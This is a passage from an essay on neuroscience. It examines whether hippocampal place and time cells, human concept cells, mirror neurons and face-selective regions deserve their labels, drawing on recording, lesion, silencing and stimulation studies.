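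O'Keefe and Krupic reviewed dozens of such experiments and concluded that responses to non-spatial stimuli almost invariably depend on location when researchers test for it. Their own table lists several exceptions. Some cells signal which lap of a track the rat is running, independently of their place fields (the areas in which a place cell fires). In another experiment, about 5% of cells fired preferentially around the reward in two different virtual environments. O'Keefe has a theory to defend, as Eichenbaum did, although Eichenbaum's laboratory, to its credit, produced some of the best evidence for the opposing view.

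These results disprove the claim that "a cell for one place" responds only to that place, since many of the cells also respond to an odour or a sound. The claim that the cell responds to its place still holds, but more narrowly, because a cell may fire there only when a certain smell is also present.

### Ten empty seconds

Place cells can also track time. MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues (2011), in *Hippocampal "time cells" bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events*, showed rats an object, made them wait about ten seconds, and then gave them a pot of scented sand. The rats had to dig if the odour was paired with the object and hold back if it was not. Of 333 hippocampal cells, 175 fired during the wait. Each typically fired at its own moment, and together they covered the whole wait, so the researchers named them "time cells".

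Location alone did not explain when many of the cells fired. The rats moved around while they waited, so a cell that fired four seconds in might have been a place cell for wherever the rat usually was by then. But the rats often returned to the same spots at different times, and many cells fired at a spot during some seconds and not others. In a statistical model, place and time together predicted the firing of 127 of the 175 cells (73%) better than either did alone. Of the other 48, place was the better single predictor for 28 and time for 20.

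O'Keefe and Krupic call the 127 cells "time-in-place" cells, which makes place the framework and time the added feature. The data do not support this description over "place-in-time". When MacDonald and colleagues measured which variable added more information, it was time in 67 of the cells and place in 60. An experimenter would have called many of these cells place cells after recording them in an ordinary box, or time cells after recording them while the rats were kept still.

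The time label, too, holds only under certain conditions. In further sessions with three of the rats, the researchers roughly doubled the delay. Of 80 active cells, 51 changed their firing in ways that neither absolute time nor the fraction of the delay elapsed could explain. Some stopped firing, some started, and others fired at a different point in the delay.

This result also changed the map theory. O'Keefe and Nadel had held that only the human hippocampus codes time, but O'Keefe and Krupic now accept that the rat hippocampus carries a time signal.

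### Moving through sound instead of space

Unlike separate odours or objects, places lie along continuous dimensions. Perhaps the hippocampus maps anything continuous that an animal has to move through, and physical space is just the example experimenters usually use. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) tested this idea in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit* by having rats move through a range of sounds.

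A rat pushed a joystick to start a tone at 2 kilohertz, and the pitch rose until the rat let go. If it let go between 15 and 22 kilohertz, it received water. The researchers varied the speed of the rise at random from trial to trial, so that rats could not succeed by counting time and so that cells tuned to time could be distinguished from cells tuned to pitch. Rats let go in the target range on 71% of trials. Most of the rats also had to keep their noses in a port during the sound, because some rats in an earlier version had moved their heads while pushing.

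Aronov and colleagues recorded 2,208 cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and 40% of them changed their firing rate during the task. Most of this activity fell into firing fields, limited stretches of the task in which a cell was active, much like place fields. The team compared fast and slow trials to find out what the fields were tied to. A field tied to the joystick press should appear at the same delay after the press on every trial, while a field tied to the tone's frequency should appear at the same frequency however long the tone took to reach it. Of 411 CA1 fields that peaked during the sound, 51% were tied to the frequency, 26% to the press and 23% to the release. In the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area with its own spatial cells, 63% of 213 fields were tied to the frequency.

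These are percentages of the fields during the sound. O'Keefe and Krupic put the frequency-tuned cells at only 5.5% of all the CA1 cells recorded.

The cells' responses depended on more than the tones themselves. When the researchers played the same sounds to three of the rats outside the task, only 1.7% of 295 cells responded, compared with 31.1% of the same cells during the task. In two other rats that heard the sounds passively but received a reward after each one, 20.2% of 248 cells were active. So hippocampal cells can follow a sound that the rat does not control, but apparently only if the sound matters to the rat.

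The researchers also let some of the rats search a box for food, to see whether the cells active in the sound task were place cells. Of 918 CA1 cells, 295 were place cells, and 74 of those (25.1%) were also active in the sound task, compared with 34.7% of the other cells. Despite this difference, how strongly a cell's firing was tied to location barely predicted how strongly it was tied to the sound task. Aronov and colleagues concluded that both tasks use the same population of cells, and that the spatial patterns may arise because location is continuous, not because physical space has a special status.

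O'Keefe and Krupic object that the rats heard the tones in only one place. A cell that fired at 8 kilohertz in that box might have been silent at 8 kilohertz in another, like the odour cells that turned out to respond only in a particular box. The objection is fair, and running the joystick task in two rooms would test it. But even if the cells need a particular place to fire, that can't explain why a cell fires at one pitch and not at another while the rat's nose stays in the same port. These cells can therefore track a continuous variable other than place.

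David Tank, one of the researchers, says in the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampus' Navigation System Goes Beyond Spatial Mapping* that the findings don't contradict the earlier work on navigation and just suggest a more general interpretation of the firing patterns. That seems right for the claim that the cells respond to location, but it is less true of the label "place cell", which names only one of the things they do.

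### New rooms and a very long tunnel

Even in experiments on space alone, the description "a cell for one place" needs qualifying. When an animal moves to a different environment, or when something important about a familiar one changes, place cells often "remap". A cell may change its firing rate, stop firing, start firing or move its field to an unrelated spot. In one virtual-reality experiment, cells' firing followed visual landmarks that moved within an oval track, but the cells did not respond to the same landmarks on a triangular track. This was true even of previously silent cells in which the researchers had created fields by injecting current.

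The claim that a place cell responds to location still holds within each environment after remapping, but the cell is not tied to the same place across environments. A label such as "place cell for the north-east corner" therefore has to name the room, and knowing a cell's field in one room may not help predict its field in another.

The description of a place cell as firing in one place does not hold in larger spaces. In *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011) compared the same rats in a standard cylinder 76 centimetres across and a box of 1.8 by 1.4 metres, and found that cells had several firing fields in the box. A cell with several fields cannot by itself indicate where the rat is, so that information has to come from many cells together.

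A box of that size is still tiny compared with the distances animals travel. Egyptian fruit bats fly up to about 30 kilometres a night to reach their favourite trees. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021), in *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, calculated that covering such a flyway with laboratory-sized fields, one per cell, would take around 10 trillion neurons, about 100 million times as many as there are in the part of the hippocampus they recorded from. They therefore expected a different code in large spaces, and built a 200-metre tunnel to look for it. Five bats flew back and forth between feeding stations at the two ends, each carrying a small device that stored the recordings.

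Of 235 cells, 196 had place fields, and these cells averaged 4.9 fields in each direction of flight. The fields ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in length. Within a single cell, the largest field was on average 4.4 times as long as the smallest, and sometimes 20 times. Only 12.2% of the cells had a single field. In a space 6 metres long, by contrast, bats' cells had single fields, as textbooks describe.

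The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The bats flew at nearly the same speed through large and small fields, and the pattern did not depend on how strictly the analysis defined a field. It also appeared on the first day and in laboratory-born bats that had never been in a large space.

Recording in a small box, like testing with a short list of pictures, limits what an experimenter can discover. Suppose a cell has 4.9 fields scattered at random over 200 metres, and treat each field as a point. A 6-metre stretch would contain none of them 86% of the time, and about 93% of the cells with any field in that stretch would have exactly one there. Most active cells would look like cells for one place because the experimenter had sampled so little of the space. Limited sampling can't be the entire explanation, since typically 30 to 40% of hippocampal cells are active in small environments,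 and this calculation gives only 14%. Large fields extending into the stretch from outside would explain some of the difference, but the code probably changes with the size of the space too.

Hippocampal coding can also change with what the animal is doing, even when the space stays the same. *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding* describes an experiment in which two bats shared a tunnel. Sometimes one bat flew alone, and sometimes the two approached each other at a combined speed of about 14 metres per second and had to avoid a collision. The cells' coding changed quickly as the bats switched between these situations.

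### The same neurons in two human tasks

Human patients can switch between unrelated tasks without weeks of training, which makes it easier to test whether a cell keeps its label. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) recorded 1,173 neurons in five epilepsy patients who did two tasks in a row. In the first, the patients watched pictures of celebrities or objects and pressed a key when one repeated. In the second, a video game called Treasure Hunt, they moved around a virtual beach with a joystick, opened four chests in turn, and later tried to recall where they had found each item.

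Some neurons responded to pictures in both tasks. In the version with faces, 102 of 608 neurons responded when a picture appeared in the first task, and 108 responded when a chest opened to reveal a picture in the second. Thirty-one neurons did both, compared with about 18 expected if the two responses were independent. In the version with objects, 15 neurons did both, compared with about seven expected by chance.

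The evidence that neurons changed what they represented is weaker. In the object version, 17 neurons responded to pictures in the first task and to a chest's position in the sequence in the second task, compared with about nine expected by chance. In the face version, 18 neurons did, compared with 16 expected by chance. Since the researchers tested many pairings of responses and this one stood out in only one version, it would be good to replicate the result in new patients. These neurons responded to pictures in general, so the result doesn't show that a concept cell for one person becomes a cell for something else.

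Surprisingly, Donoghue and colleagues found no reliable place cells during the game. About 5% of neurons appeared to follow the player's position, about the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level. Slightly more, 7%, followed the location of the chest the player was heading for. They suggest that place cells did not show up because the game directs attention to distant chests. Studies using other games have found human place cells, so even within navigation, the kind of spatial cell an experiment finds may depend on what the player has to do.

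Another way to challenge a human cell's label is to teach the patient something new, because learning can make a list of the cell's triggers out of date by the end of a session. In 2015 Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried had patients learn to associate pictures of people with pictures of unrelated places by viewing each person at the paired place. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to one picture in a pair began to respond to the other as well, but not to pictures from other pairs.

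### One person in two stories

If human concept cells behaved like the odour cells in the two-box experiment, a cell might respond to an actor only in a particular setting. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine patients in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. In each session they chose two people or places, at least one of which had made a recorded neuron respond, and wrote two short stories about each. Every story had a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator is travelling at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and meets Jackie Chan, who likes the narrator's colourful shirt. The patients learned all four stories and then retold each one 10 to 15 times, prompted by a picture representing its time.

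Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently depending on the story. With 33 tests at the 1% level, chance alone would produce at least one such result 28% of the time. Twenty-two of the 33 units could be analysed while the patients retold the stories. Sixteen still responded more to one of the two people or places, and none responded differently depending on the story.

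A test can find no significant difference because the data are too noisy, so Rey and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference between two responses is small. At least 95% of the comparisons without a significant difference passed. They also trained a statistical decoder on all the units in a session, including those with no obvious response. It identified the person or place correctly 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50% for both.

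The two decoding figures are not quite comparable. The researchers chose the people and places because a neuron responded to them, but they did not search for neurons that responded to a story. Still, if cells for particular stories were as common as concept cells, the study should have found some. The earlier estimate was that a unit responds to about 0.54% of the things a person knows. At that rate, testing 737 units with four stories each would give about 16 responses. None of the 704 other units distinguished between the stories during learning. Cells for whole stories could still exist if they are much rarer than concept cells.

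The response claim for these cells held up in a test it could easily have failed. It held when the story changed and mostly held when the task changed, with 31 of the 33 units also responding significantly when the patients merely looked at the pictures. The firing during retelling is particularly useful evidence because it began before the patient said the name and without the person's picture on the screen. The test doesn't strengthen or weaken the exclusivity claim, since each session involved only two people or places, and the 2015 result shows that cells can acquire new triggers. The two findings are compatible because a cell can gain a second trigger through learning and still respond to the first one in every story.

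Other recordings in humans gave similar results. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, asked patients to remember where pictures had appeared on a three-by-three grid. Neurons in several areas responded to particular pictures, and 8.8% of neurons in the parahippocampal cortex responded to particular squares. Both kinds kept their preferences when the patients later recalled the locations. A few neurons responded to both pictures and squares, but mostly separate neurons responded to each.

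Labels for more abstract judgements seem less stable. In *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* (Cao, Todorov and colleagues, 2022), patients saw the same 300 computer-generated faces in two tasks, judging how trustworthy the faces looked in one and how dominant in the other. The neurons coded facial features the same way in both tasks, but how they coded trustworthiness and dominance depended on which of the two the patient was judging.

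### Why rats and people might differ

A rat cell that responds to an odour can fall silent when the box changes, but in people the response to Jackie Chan stayed the same when the story changed. Rey and colleagues think that the two species store memories differently. A rat might have a cell for an odour in a particular box, whereas a person would remember meeting Jackie Chan at the waterfalls by activating the cells for Jackie Chan and the cells for the waterfalls together. This could also explain why fMRI studies have found that context affects the human hippocampus. fMRI pools the activity of many cells, so the signal would change when a different set of place-related cells became active, even if each cell responded as before. The researchers speculate that the difference between the species comes from language, which lets the human hippocampus receive the meaning of a stimulus separately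 from its circumstances.

The rat and human experiments differ in ways that might explain their different results. The rats physically moved between boxes, while the patients stayed in a hospital bed and heard about the waterfalls. Human cells might also depend on context if the patients really moved, and rat cells might not if rats could be told about a change of context. The patients also already knew the people and places well, whereas the rats were learning something new about odours. Two earlier studies reported human neurons that responded to combinations, but Rey and colleagues consider that evidence weak because one study involved learning from a single trial and the other did not directly compare the relevant responses. They agree that settling the matter will take the same experiment in several species.

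### Cells with no one-word label

Many of the rat cells above respond to a combination of variables, which is called mixed selectivity. These cells are especially hard to label when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Three hypothetical cells illustrate this, using the experiment in which rats had to choose odour X in box A and odour Y in box B. Their firing rates are given below in spikes per second. The mixed cell's response is more clear-cut than that of any real hippocampal cell.

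| What the rat sniffs | Odour cell | Place cell | Mixed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in box A (food) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X in box B (no food) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y in box A (no food) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y in box B (food) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An experimenter who used only odour X would call the mixed cell a place cell for box A, and one who used only odour Y would call it a place cell for box B. Averaged over both odours, the cell fires at 5 spikes per second in either box, so place would seem to have no effect on it. All three measurements are correct, but a label based on any one of them would fail in the next experiment.

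Suppose the experimenter has recorded only the odour cell and the mixed cell. Neither fires more in one box than in the other on average, but the experimenter can tell which box the rat is in by looking at both. If both fire or both are silent, the rat is in box A, and if exactly one fires, it is in box B. So a population can carry information about a variable that none of its cells appears to represent.

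In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* reports that many of these neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task. When the researchers removed individual cells' selectivity for any one aspect from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the whole population. A search for cells that each responded to only one aspect would have missed this information.

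Mixed cells also make some problems easier to solve. In the simplest case, a neuron that receives input from the odour cell and the place cell computes a weighted sum of the two and fires if the total is high enough. No choice of weights will make it fire for both of the pots with food and neither of the others. The totals for the two rewarded rows of the table always have the same sum as those for the two unrewarded rows, so the rewarded totals can't both be higher. The mixed cell separates the rows by itself. A cell that only added odour and place would not help, because its output would be another weighted sum. The usefulness of mixed cells may be why odour-in-place cells became so much more common as the rats learned the task, although the map theory also expects features to become attached to places with experience.

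Donoghue and colleagues distinguish mixed selectivity from what they saw in their patients, where a neuron had one clear preference in the first task and a different one in the second. This distinction depends on whether the task itself counts as a variable. If it does, a neuron whose firing varies with pictures in one task and with the order of chests in another responds to a combination of task and stimulus, like the mixed cell in the table. Within either task alone, a simple label would seem to fit it.

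## What damage, silencing and stimulation show

Recordings can show that a cell fires whenever something happens, but not whether the brain uses the firing. A kettle's indicator light comes on whenever the water is heating, but the water would boil without it. To test a claim about what a cell or region does, researchers need to see how behaviour changes when the brain is damaged or its activity is altered. They can study people with brain damage, silence a region with a drug or magnetic pulses, or make cells fire with electricity or light.

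If behaviour changes when a region is damaged, silenced or stimulated, the region matters for that behaviour, but what it does is still unclear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call whether a region matters its causal relevance and what it does its causal role. If people get worse at naming actions when a region is silenced, the region might recognise actions, analyse the shapes of hands, or hold the picture in memory while the person decides. To tell these apart, researchers need control tasks that share some steps with action naming but not others.

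### A song lost and recovered

Silencing a region can disrupt a behaviour even when the region doesn't produce it. In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues silenced a region called Nif in zebra finches, which sing a learned song. This disrupted the song immediately, but when they destroyed Nif permanently, the birds recovered their song within days. Nif sends signals to HVC, another region that controls song. The sudden loss of those signals disrupted HVC's own activity, and the song returned as that activity recovered. A researcher who had only silenced Nif might have concluded that it produces the song. The team found a similar mismatch in rats, which lost a learned movement when the motor cortex was briefly silenced but recovered it after permanent damage.

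Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction by hiding a region's role, because other parts of the brain may take over its job. Spare capacity can also hide a role. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing to move. When researchers silenced part of the motor cortex on one side of the brain, the preparatory activity there recovered quickly, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Silencing only one side could have made this activity look more robust than it was.

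### Monkeys without F5

The most direct test of the original claim about mirror neurons would be to silence area F5 in a monkey and see whether the monkey still recognises a grasp. In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys* (2009), Hickok pointed out that nobody had reported a monkey losing this ability after F5 was disrupted. Disrupting F5 had impaired monkeys' own grasping, but one would expect that of any area that helps control the hand. Savaki (2021) describes the effect as slower movement with no other motor or cognitive deficit, but the lack of a cognitive deficit means little unless somebody tested whether the monkeys could still recognise a grasp.

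Giacomo Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero had argued that testing the theory by damaging the mirror system was not feasible. They said that the system spans both hemispheres and includes parietal areas, that other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and that destroying the whole system would cause problems too broad to interpret. Hickok replied that if disrupting F5 is enough to impair grasping, and understanding depends on the same motor representations, then disrupting F5 should impair understanding too. Accepting that other mechanisms can recognise actions seems more damaging to the theory than the lack of an experiment, because it means a monkey could understand a grasp without its mirror neurons.

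At least part of the test looks feasible now. *Behavioral effects of continuous theta-burst stimulation in macaque parietal cortex* reports that magnetic pulses over a parietal region containing mirror neurons disrupted monkeys' grasping. Researchers could apply the same pulses before a task in which the monkey must tell other individuals' actions apart.

### Imitation

In people, researchers have to rely on strokes and magnetic pulses, which affect whole regions. Mirror neurons are a minority of the cells even in F5, so the human evidence is about regions thought to contain them, not about the mirror neurons themselves.

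Of the functions proposed for mirror neurons, imitation has the best evidence. In 2003 Marc Heiser and colleagues had volunteers press keys either by copying a finger movement on a screen or by following a spatial cue. Magnetic pulses over Broca's area made them worse at copying but not at following the cue. Both tasks required the same finger movements, so the pulses had not simply impaired finger movement. In a later review, Heyes and Catmur see strong evidence that mirror regions help people copy the form of a movement, and the defenders of mirror neurons agree.

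But adult macaques don't imitate, as Hickok notes, and Rizzolatti and Craighero accept that imitation can't be the primary function of mirror neurons. So imitation, the best-supported role of the human regions, could not have been the role of the monkey cells.

Brain damage can also impair imitation more than comprehension. *Cortical Activation during Action Observation, Action Execution, and Interpersonal Synchrony in Adults* describes studies in which patients with damage to the left parietal lobe made spatial and timing errors when imitating gestures but relatively few errors in understanding them.

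### Identifying actions

If people recognise an action by activating their own plan for it, patients who have lost the plan should fail to recognise the action. Across groups of patients, the ability to perform actions and the ability to recognise them tend to go together. In one study of 37 people with damage to one side of the brain, skill at using objects correlated at 0.58 with recognising mimed actions. Hickok emphasises the individuals who don't fit this pattern. One patient in another study recognised only 20% of actions but used every object correctly, and others showed the reverse.

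Patients who recognise actions they can't perform are the main problem for the theory. The opposite deficit, being able to use a hammer but not recognise hammering, may simply come from damage at an earlier, visual stage. But a patient who recognises hammering and can't do it seems to have kept the understanding without the motor plan, unless the damage lies between the plan and the muscles. That explanation is hard to apply to Gail D., a signer with a large lesion in the left frontal lobe, who had severe trouble producing sign language but still understood it well.

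The defenders reply partly by pointing to where the damage is. *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, a 2022 review by Bonini, Gallese and colleagues, cites studies in which patients who judged others' actions poorly tended to have damage in the left frontal, parietal or temporal cortex. It also cites an experiment by John Michael and colleagues in which magnetic stimulation of the premotor hand area made people worse at recognising mimed hand actions, while stimulation of the lip area made them worse at recognising mouth actions. The experiment is good evidence that the premotor cortex matters for recognising actions, because a general disturbance would have affected both kinds of action at both sites.

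Michael and colleagues concluded that the premotor cortex contributes to understanding. Catmur (2014) disagreed in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*. The simplest of the three tasks only required participants to match an action to the one they had just seen. The second also required matching the action to an object, and the third required choosing the object that suited the context. Stimulation impaired all three, with no significant difference between them. If the premotor cortex contributed to the extra steps, stimulation should have impaired the harder tasks more. All three tasks required perceiving the action. Catmur adds that the disturbance might have spread from motor areas to visual ones through learned connections, which would be the same problem as with Nif and HVC.

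*Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (Thompson, Bird and Catmur, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate identifying actions from identifying intentions. In each trial, 36 volunteers read a phrase and then decided whether it matched a still picture of a hand miming an action. The phrase named either the action, such as "to turn", or the intention, such as "to open". Both kinds of phrase were used with the same pictures and matched for length, frequency and abstractness. In a control task, the pictures showed household appliances. For example, a fan might follow "to rotate" or "to cool". In each trial, volunteers received two magnetic pulses to either the left inferior frontal gyrus, a human mirror region, or the top of the head.

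People took an average of 885 milliseconds to judge the hands when the pulses were frontal, compared with 788 when they were at the top of the head. For appliances, the averages were 759 and 720, which was not a significant difference. Frontal pulses slowed judgements of actions by about 102 milliseconds and judgements of intentions by about 93. So the region matters for both judgements, but there was no sign that it contributes anything additional to judging intentions. Thompson and colleagues infer that the region helps people identify the action, which they must do before they can work out the intention.

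The volunteers whose action judgements slowed most also slowed most on intentions, which the researchers take as further support. But action and intention trials were mixed within blocks, so anything that slowed a person during a block of hand trials would have affected both. Accuracy also fell by about three percentage points with frontal pulses, and this loss was not specific to hands. The experiment still limits the claim, because whatever the region does for intentions, it seems to do equally for actions.

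### Reading intentions

Other stimulation experiments have found effects on how people recognise intentions. *Understanding intentions from actions*, a commentary, describes one in which people watched truthful and deceptive actions that differed slightly in how the actor moved. Inhibiting the inferior frontal gyrus made them worse at telling the two apart. Inhibiting the temporo-parietal junction, a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, did not. There was also no such effect on a visual task of similar difficulty.

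Some counter-evidence comes from the parietal cortex. In *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule Impairs the Ability to Attribute Intention to Action* (2020), Patri, Cavallo and colleagues showed 16 people pairs of videos in which a hand reached for a bottle, once to drink and once to pour. When asked to pick the video with a given intention, participants normally got about 57% right, where guessing would give 50%. After 40 seconds of magnetic stimulation over the left inferior parietal lobule, they no longer did better than chance. Stimulation had no significant effect on how well another 19 people judged in which video the wrist rose higher. This held even when the researchers compared trials on which the two tasks were equally hard.

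The wrist task suggests that people could still see differences in the movement but no longer connected them with the right intention. A statistical model of individual choices was consistent with this. Participants' choices still depended on details of the movement, but less on the details that distinguished drinking from pouring.

Even so, the participants' performance could fall by only seven percentage points, and "intention" meant what the hand would do next. Recognising that a certain reach usually comes before pouring may not require knowing what the person wants. Patri and colleagues found no effect of frontal stimulation, but their frontal site was roughly two centimetres from the one Thompson and colleagues used, so the results don't conflict.

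Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they stimulated only one mirror region and that parietal areas might contribute to inferring intentions. In a follow-up with 37 people, they scanned 21 areas that were active both when people moved and when they watched movements. None responded more when people judged intentions than when they judged actions, while some areas associated with thinking about minds did. But scans can't rule out a causal contribution. Heyes and Catmur conclude that mirror areas do not help people infer intentions, which is reasonable for the frontal areas but too firm for the parietal ones.

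### Perceiving speech

If people perceive speech using the motor system that produces it, damage to that system should leave them unable to follow what others say. Paul Broca's patient Leborgne could say little more than "tan", yet Broca reported that he understood almost everything. In a more recent test with 236 items, nine people with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech slow and effortful, understood single words as well as healthy people did. The lesions that cause this condition are often large enough to cover the whole mirror system of the left hemisphere.

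Patients with Broca's aphasia often do badly at judging whether two syllables, such as "ba" and "da", are the same. This seems to support the motor account, but Hickok argues that the task depends on abilities that ordinary listening doesn't need, such as holding sounds in memory. In one study, 19 patients were impaired at comparing syllables but made no mistakes in matching a spoken word to a picture, even when another picture showed something with a similar-sounding name. Nine others had trouble with the words but not with the syllables. People with a rare condition can repeat what they hear but hardly understand it, so working motor speech areas are not enough for comprehension.

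Bonini and colleagues respond that disturbing the frontal motor areas changes how well people discriminate speech sounds. Hickok had already conceded that these areas might help, particularly in noise, and Heyes and Catmur find compelling evidence that they do. The two sides now mostly agree that these areas make a modest contribution and that listeners can usually manage without it. This is a much smaller role than the 1996 speculation suggested.

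Defenders of mirror neurons have meanwhile changed their main claim about what the system does. Bonini and colleagues now propose that it helps animals plan suitable responses to others, which may be quite different from the actions they observe. They no longer think it simply matches an observed action to the observer's plan for the same action. Part of their causal evidence comes from rats, which normally freeze when they see another rat receive a shock but freeze less when a drug silences their anterior cingulate cortex. The result supports the broader theory, but it doesn't show what the original mirror neurons do, because those are different cells in a different region, F5. In Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Hickok complains that the definition grew until the idea became an "untestable theory".

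### The "broken mirror" account of autism

Under the "broken mirror" hypothesis, autism is in effect naturally occurring damage to the mirror system, so autistic people should have difficulty with tasks that depend on that system. Press, Richardson and Bird (2010), in *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions*, asked adults to make an angry or surprised expression, chosen in advance, as soon as they saw a face make either one. People tend to respond faster when the two expressions match, because seeing an expression prompts them to copy it. The autistic adults showed this automatic imitation too.

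Studies of brain activity also give the hypothesis little support. Many measured the mu rhythm, electrical activity over the motor areas that weakens when people move or watch others move. Hobson and Bishop (2017), in *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, concluded that these studies had mostly not produced robust evidence that the mirror system plays a role in autism, language or social processes. Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, also found insufficient support for the original hypothesis. They preferred a combination of two newer models, one of which attributes the difference to the systems that regulate mirroring.

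The hypothesis also led to therapies that trained autistic children to imitate. Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research*, report that these therapies have limited empirical support and that many of the supposed differences in brain activity did not replicate consistently. They also argue that prejudice made it easier for researchers to believe that autistic people lacked a basic human capacity. Bonini and colleagues concede that there is "no conclusive evidence" for the hypothesis, though they credit it with drawing attention to autistic people's difficulties with movement. *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism*, a 2025 review, still presents disrupted mirroring as a possible cause of social difficulties.

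### Currents that change a face

Interventions support the claimed role much better for face regions. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed current through electrodes over two face-selective patches in an epilepsy patient's right fusiform gyrus. To the patient, the face of the person in front of him seemed to turn into somebody else's. When the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, he saw no change. A later study of ten patients found such distortions after stimulation on the right, while stimulation on the left mostly caused other visual effects, such as flashes.

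Electrically stimulating a face region can also change how people see things that are not faces. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues, including Kanwisher, stimulated face-selective sites while a patient looked at a box, a ball and written characters. He saw parts of a face appear on them. He could still recognise the objects, so the stimulation seems to have added a face to what he saw rather than disrupted his perception of the objects.

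Evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. Some people become face-blind after an injury to the underside of the brain, and can no longer recognise even relatives by their faces. A patient known as C.K. recognised faces normally but had great difficulty recognising objects. Together, such cases show that recognising faces and recognising objects depend on at least partly separate processes. But natural injuries rarely follow the borders of a region on a scan. Another patient, P.S., was face-blind although her right fusiform face area was intact and still responded more to faces than to objects. An active face area is therefore not enough for recognising people by their faces.

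In 2014 Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues tested the expertise hypothesis by training two face-blind patients on Greebles, the invented objects from the earlier scans. Both learned to recognise individual Greebles about as well as healthy people did, but remained poor at recognising faces after similar training. This counts against the idea that people use exactly the same mechanism to tell faces apart as they do for Greebles. The fusiform face area could still contribute to both, since the patients may have learned Greebles in an unusual way.

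Researchers can target a single face patch in monkeys. In 2006 Arash Afraz and colleagues had monkeys sort blurry, noisy pictures into faces and non-faces. A weak current at face-selective sites made the monkeys choose "face" more often. In 2017 Srivatsun Sadagopan and colleagues used a drug to silence the middle face patch while monkeys looked for faces, bodies and objects in natural scenes. The monkeys got worse at finding faces but not at finding bodies or objects, and silencing nearby tissue had no such effect. The patch's weaker responses to objects did not seem to be necessary for finding them, at least in this task.

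Sebastian Moeller, Doris Tsao and colleagues found an effect less exclusive to faces the same year. Their monkeys judged whether two successive pictures were the same, and electrically stimulating a face patch often made them report a difference between identical faces. Stimulation did not affect their judgments of many objects, but it did affect their judgments of some that were round like a face, such as apples, and of some cartoon houses. It even affected their judgments of certain objects that did not activate the patch.

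Those last objects show why stimulating a region and silencing it are different tests. The patch was not responding to the objects, so it probably wasn't helping the monkey see them. The current added a signal that the rest of the brain had to interpret. Stimulation shows what activity in the patch can do, while silencing comes closer to showing what the monkey normally needs that activity for. As Hu and colleagues point out, experiments like these establish that face-selective neurons are involved in perceiving faces, but not what computation those neurons perform.

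### Making a mouse lick in the wrong place

In 1982 Richard Morris, O'Keefe and colleagues improved on the maze studies behind the map theory by putting rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform just below the surface. Rats without a hippocampus had great trouble finding the platform. They swam straight to one they could see, which showed that they could still swim and wanted to get out, so the problem was specific to finding a place from memory. But the damage had removed cells that respond to odours, time and other things along with the place cells, so the experiment couldn't show that the loss of place cells was responsible.

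In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues tested place cells much more selectively, using mice whose hippocampal neurons fired in response to light. The mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked a spout at one location to get a reward. The researchers recorded where hippocampal cells fired, then used a laser to activate a small number that fired at the rewarded location. When they activated these cells elsewhere in the corridor, the mice licked more there, as though they had reached the reward. Activating cells that fired at the start of the corridor did not have this effect.

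Stimulating place cells with a laser gave the best causal evidence for any of the cells in the four original cases, because the researchers chose the cells by their responses and left most of their neighbours alone. The experiment shows that firing in a few place cells can influence where a mouse looks for a reward. It doesn't show that the mouse needs those cells, and the laser may have produced an unnatural pattern of firing that affected other cells.

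It is also uncertain whether the cells signalled place or reward. The mouse expected a drink at the rewarded location, and some hippocampal cells fire near a reward in more than one environment, so cells that signalled reward could have produced the same licking. The cells for the start of the corridor are an imperfect control, because that location differed in both position and expected reward. A more informative experiment would train mice to do different things at two equally rewarded places, such as licking to the left at one and to the right at the other, and test whether activating the cells for each place produces the matching response.

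### Why nobody has silenced a concept cell

No comparable experiment exists for concept cells, and the main evidence for their role in memory still comes from brain damage like Henry Molaison's. In 1953, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could then form almost no new conscious memories, but he still recognised people who had been famous before the operation. His preserved recognition supports the view that people don't need hippocampal concept cells to recognise a familiar actress. His memory loss is only indirect evidence that these cells help to form memories about her, because the operation also removed the other cells in that tissue.

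A 2010 experiment came closer to using the cells one at a time. Moran Cerf and colleagues showed patients two overlapping pictures, each driving a different cell, and asked them to make one picture stand out by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the pictures according to how the cells fired. The patients usually succeeded, so they could evidently control the firing by choosing what to think about. But the computer acted on the firing, so the experiment didn't test what the rest of the brain does with it.

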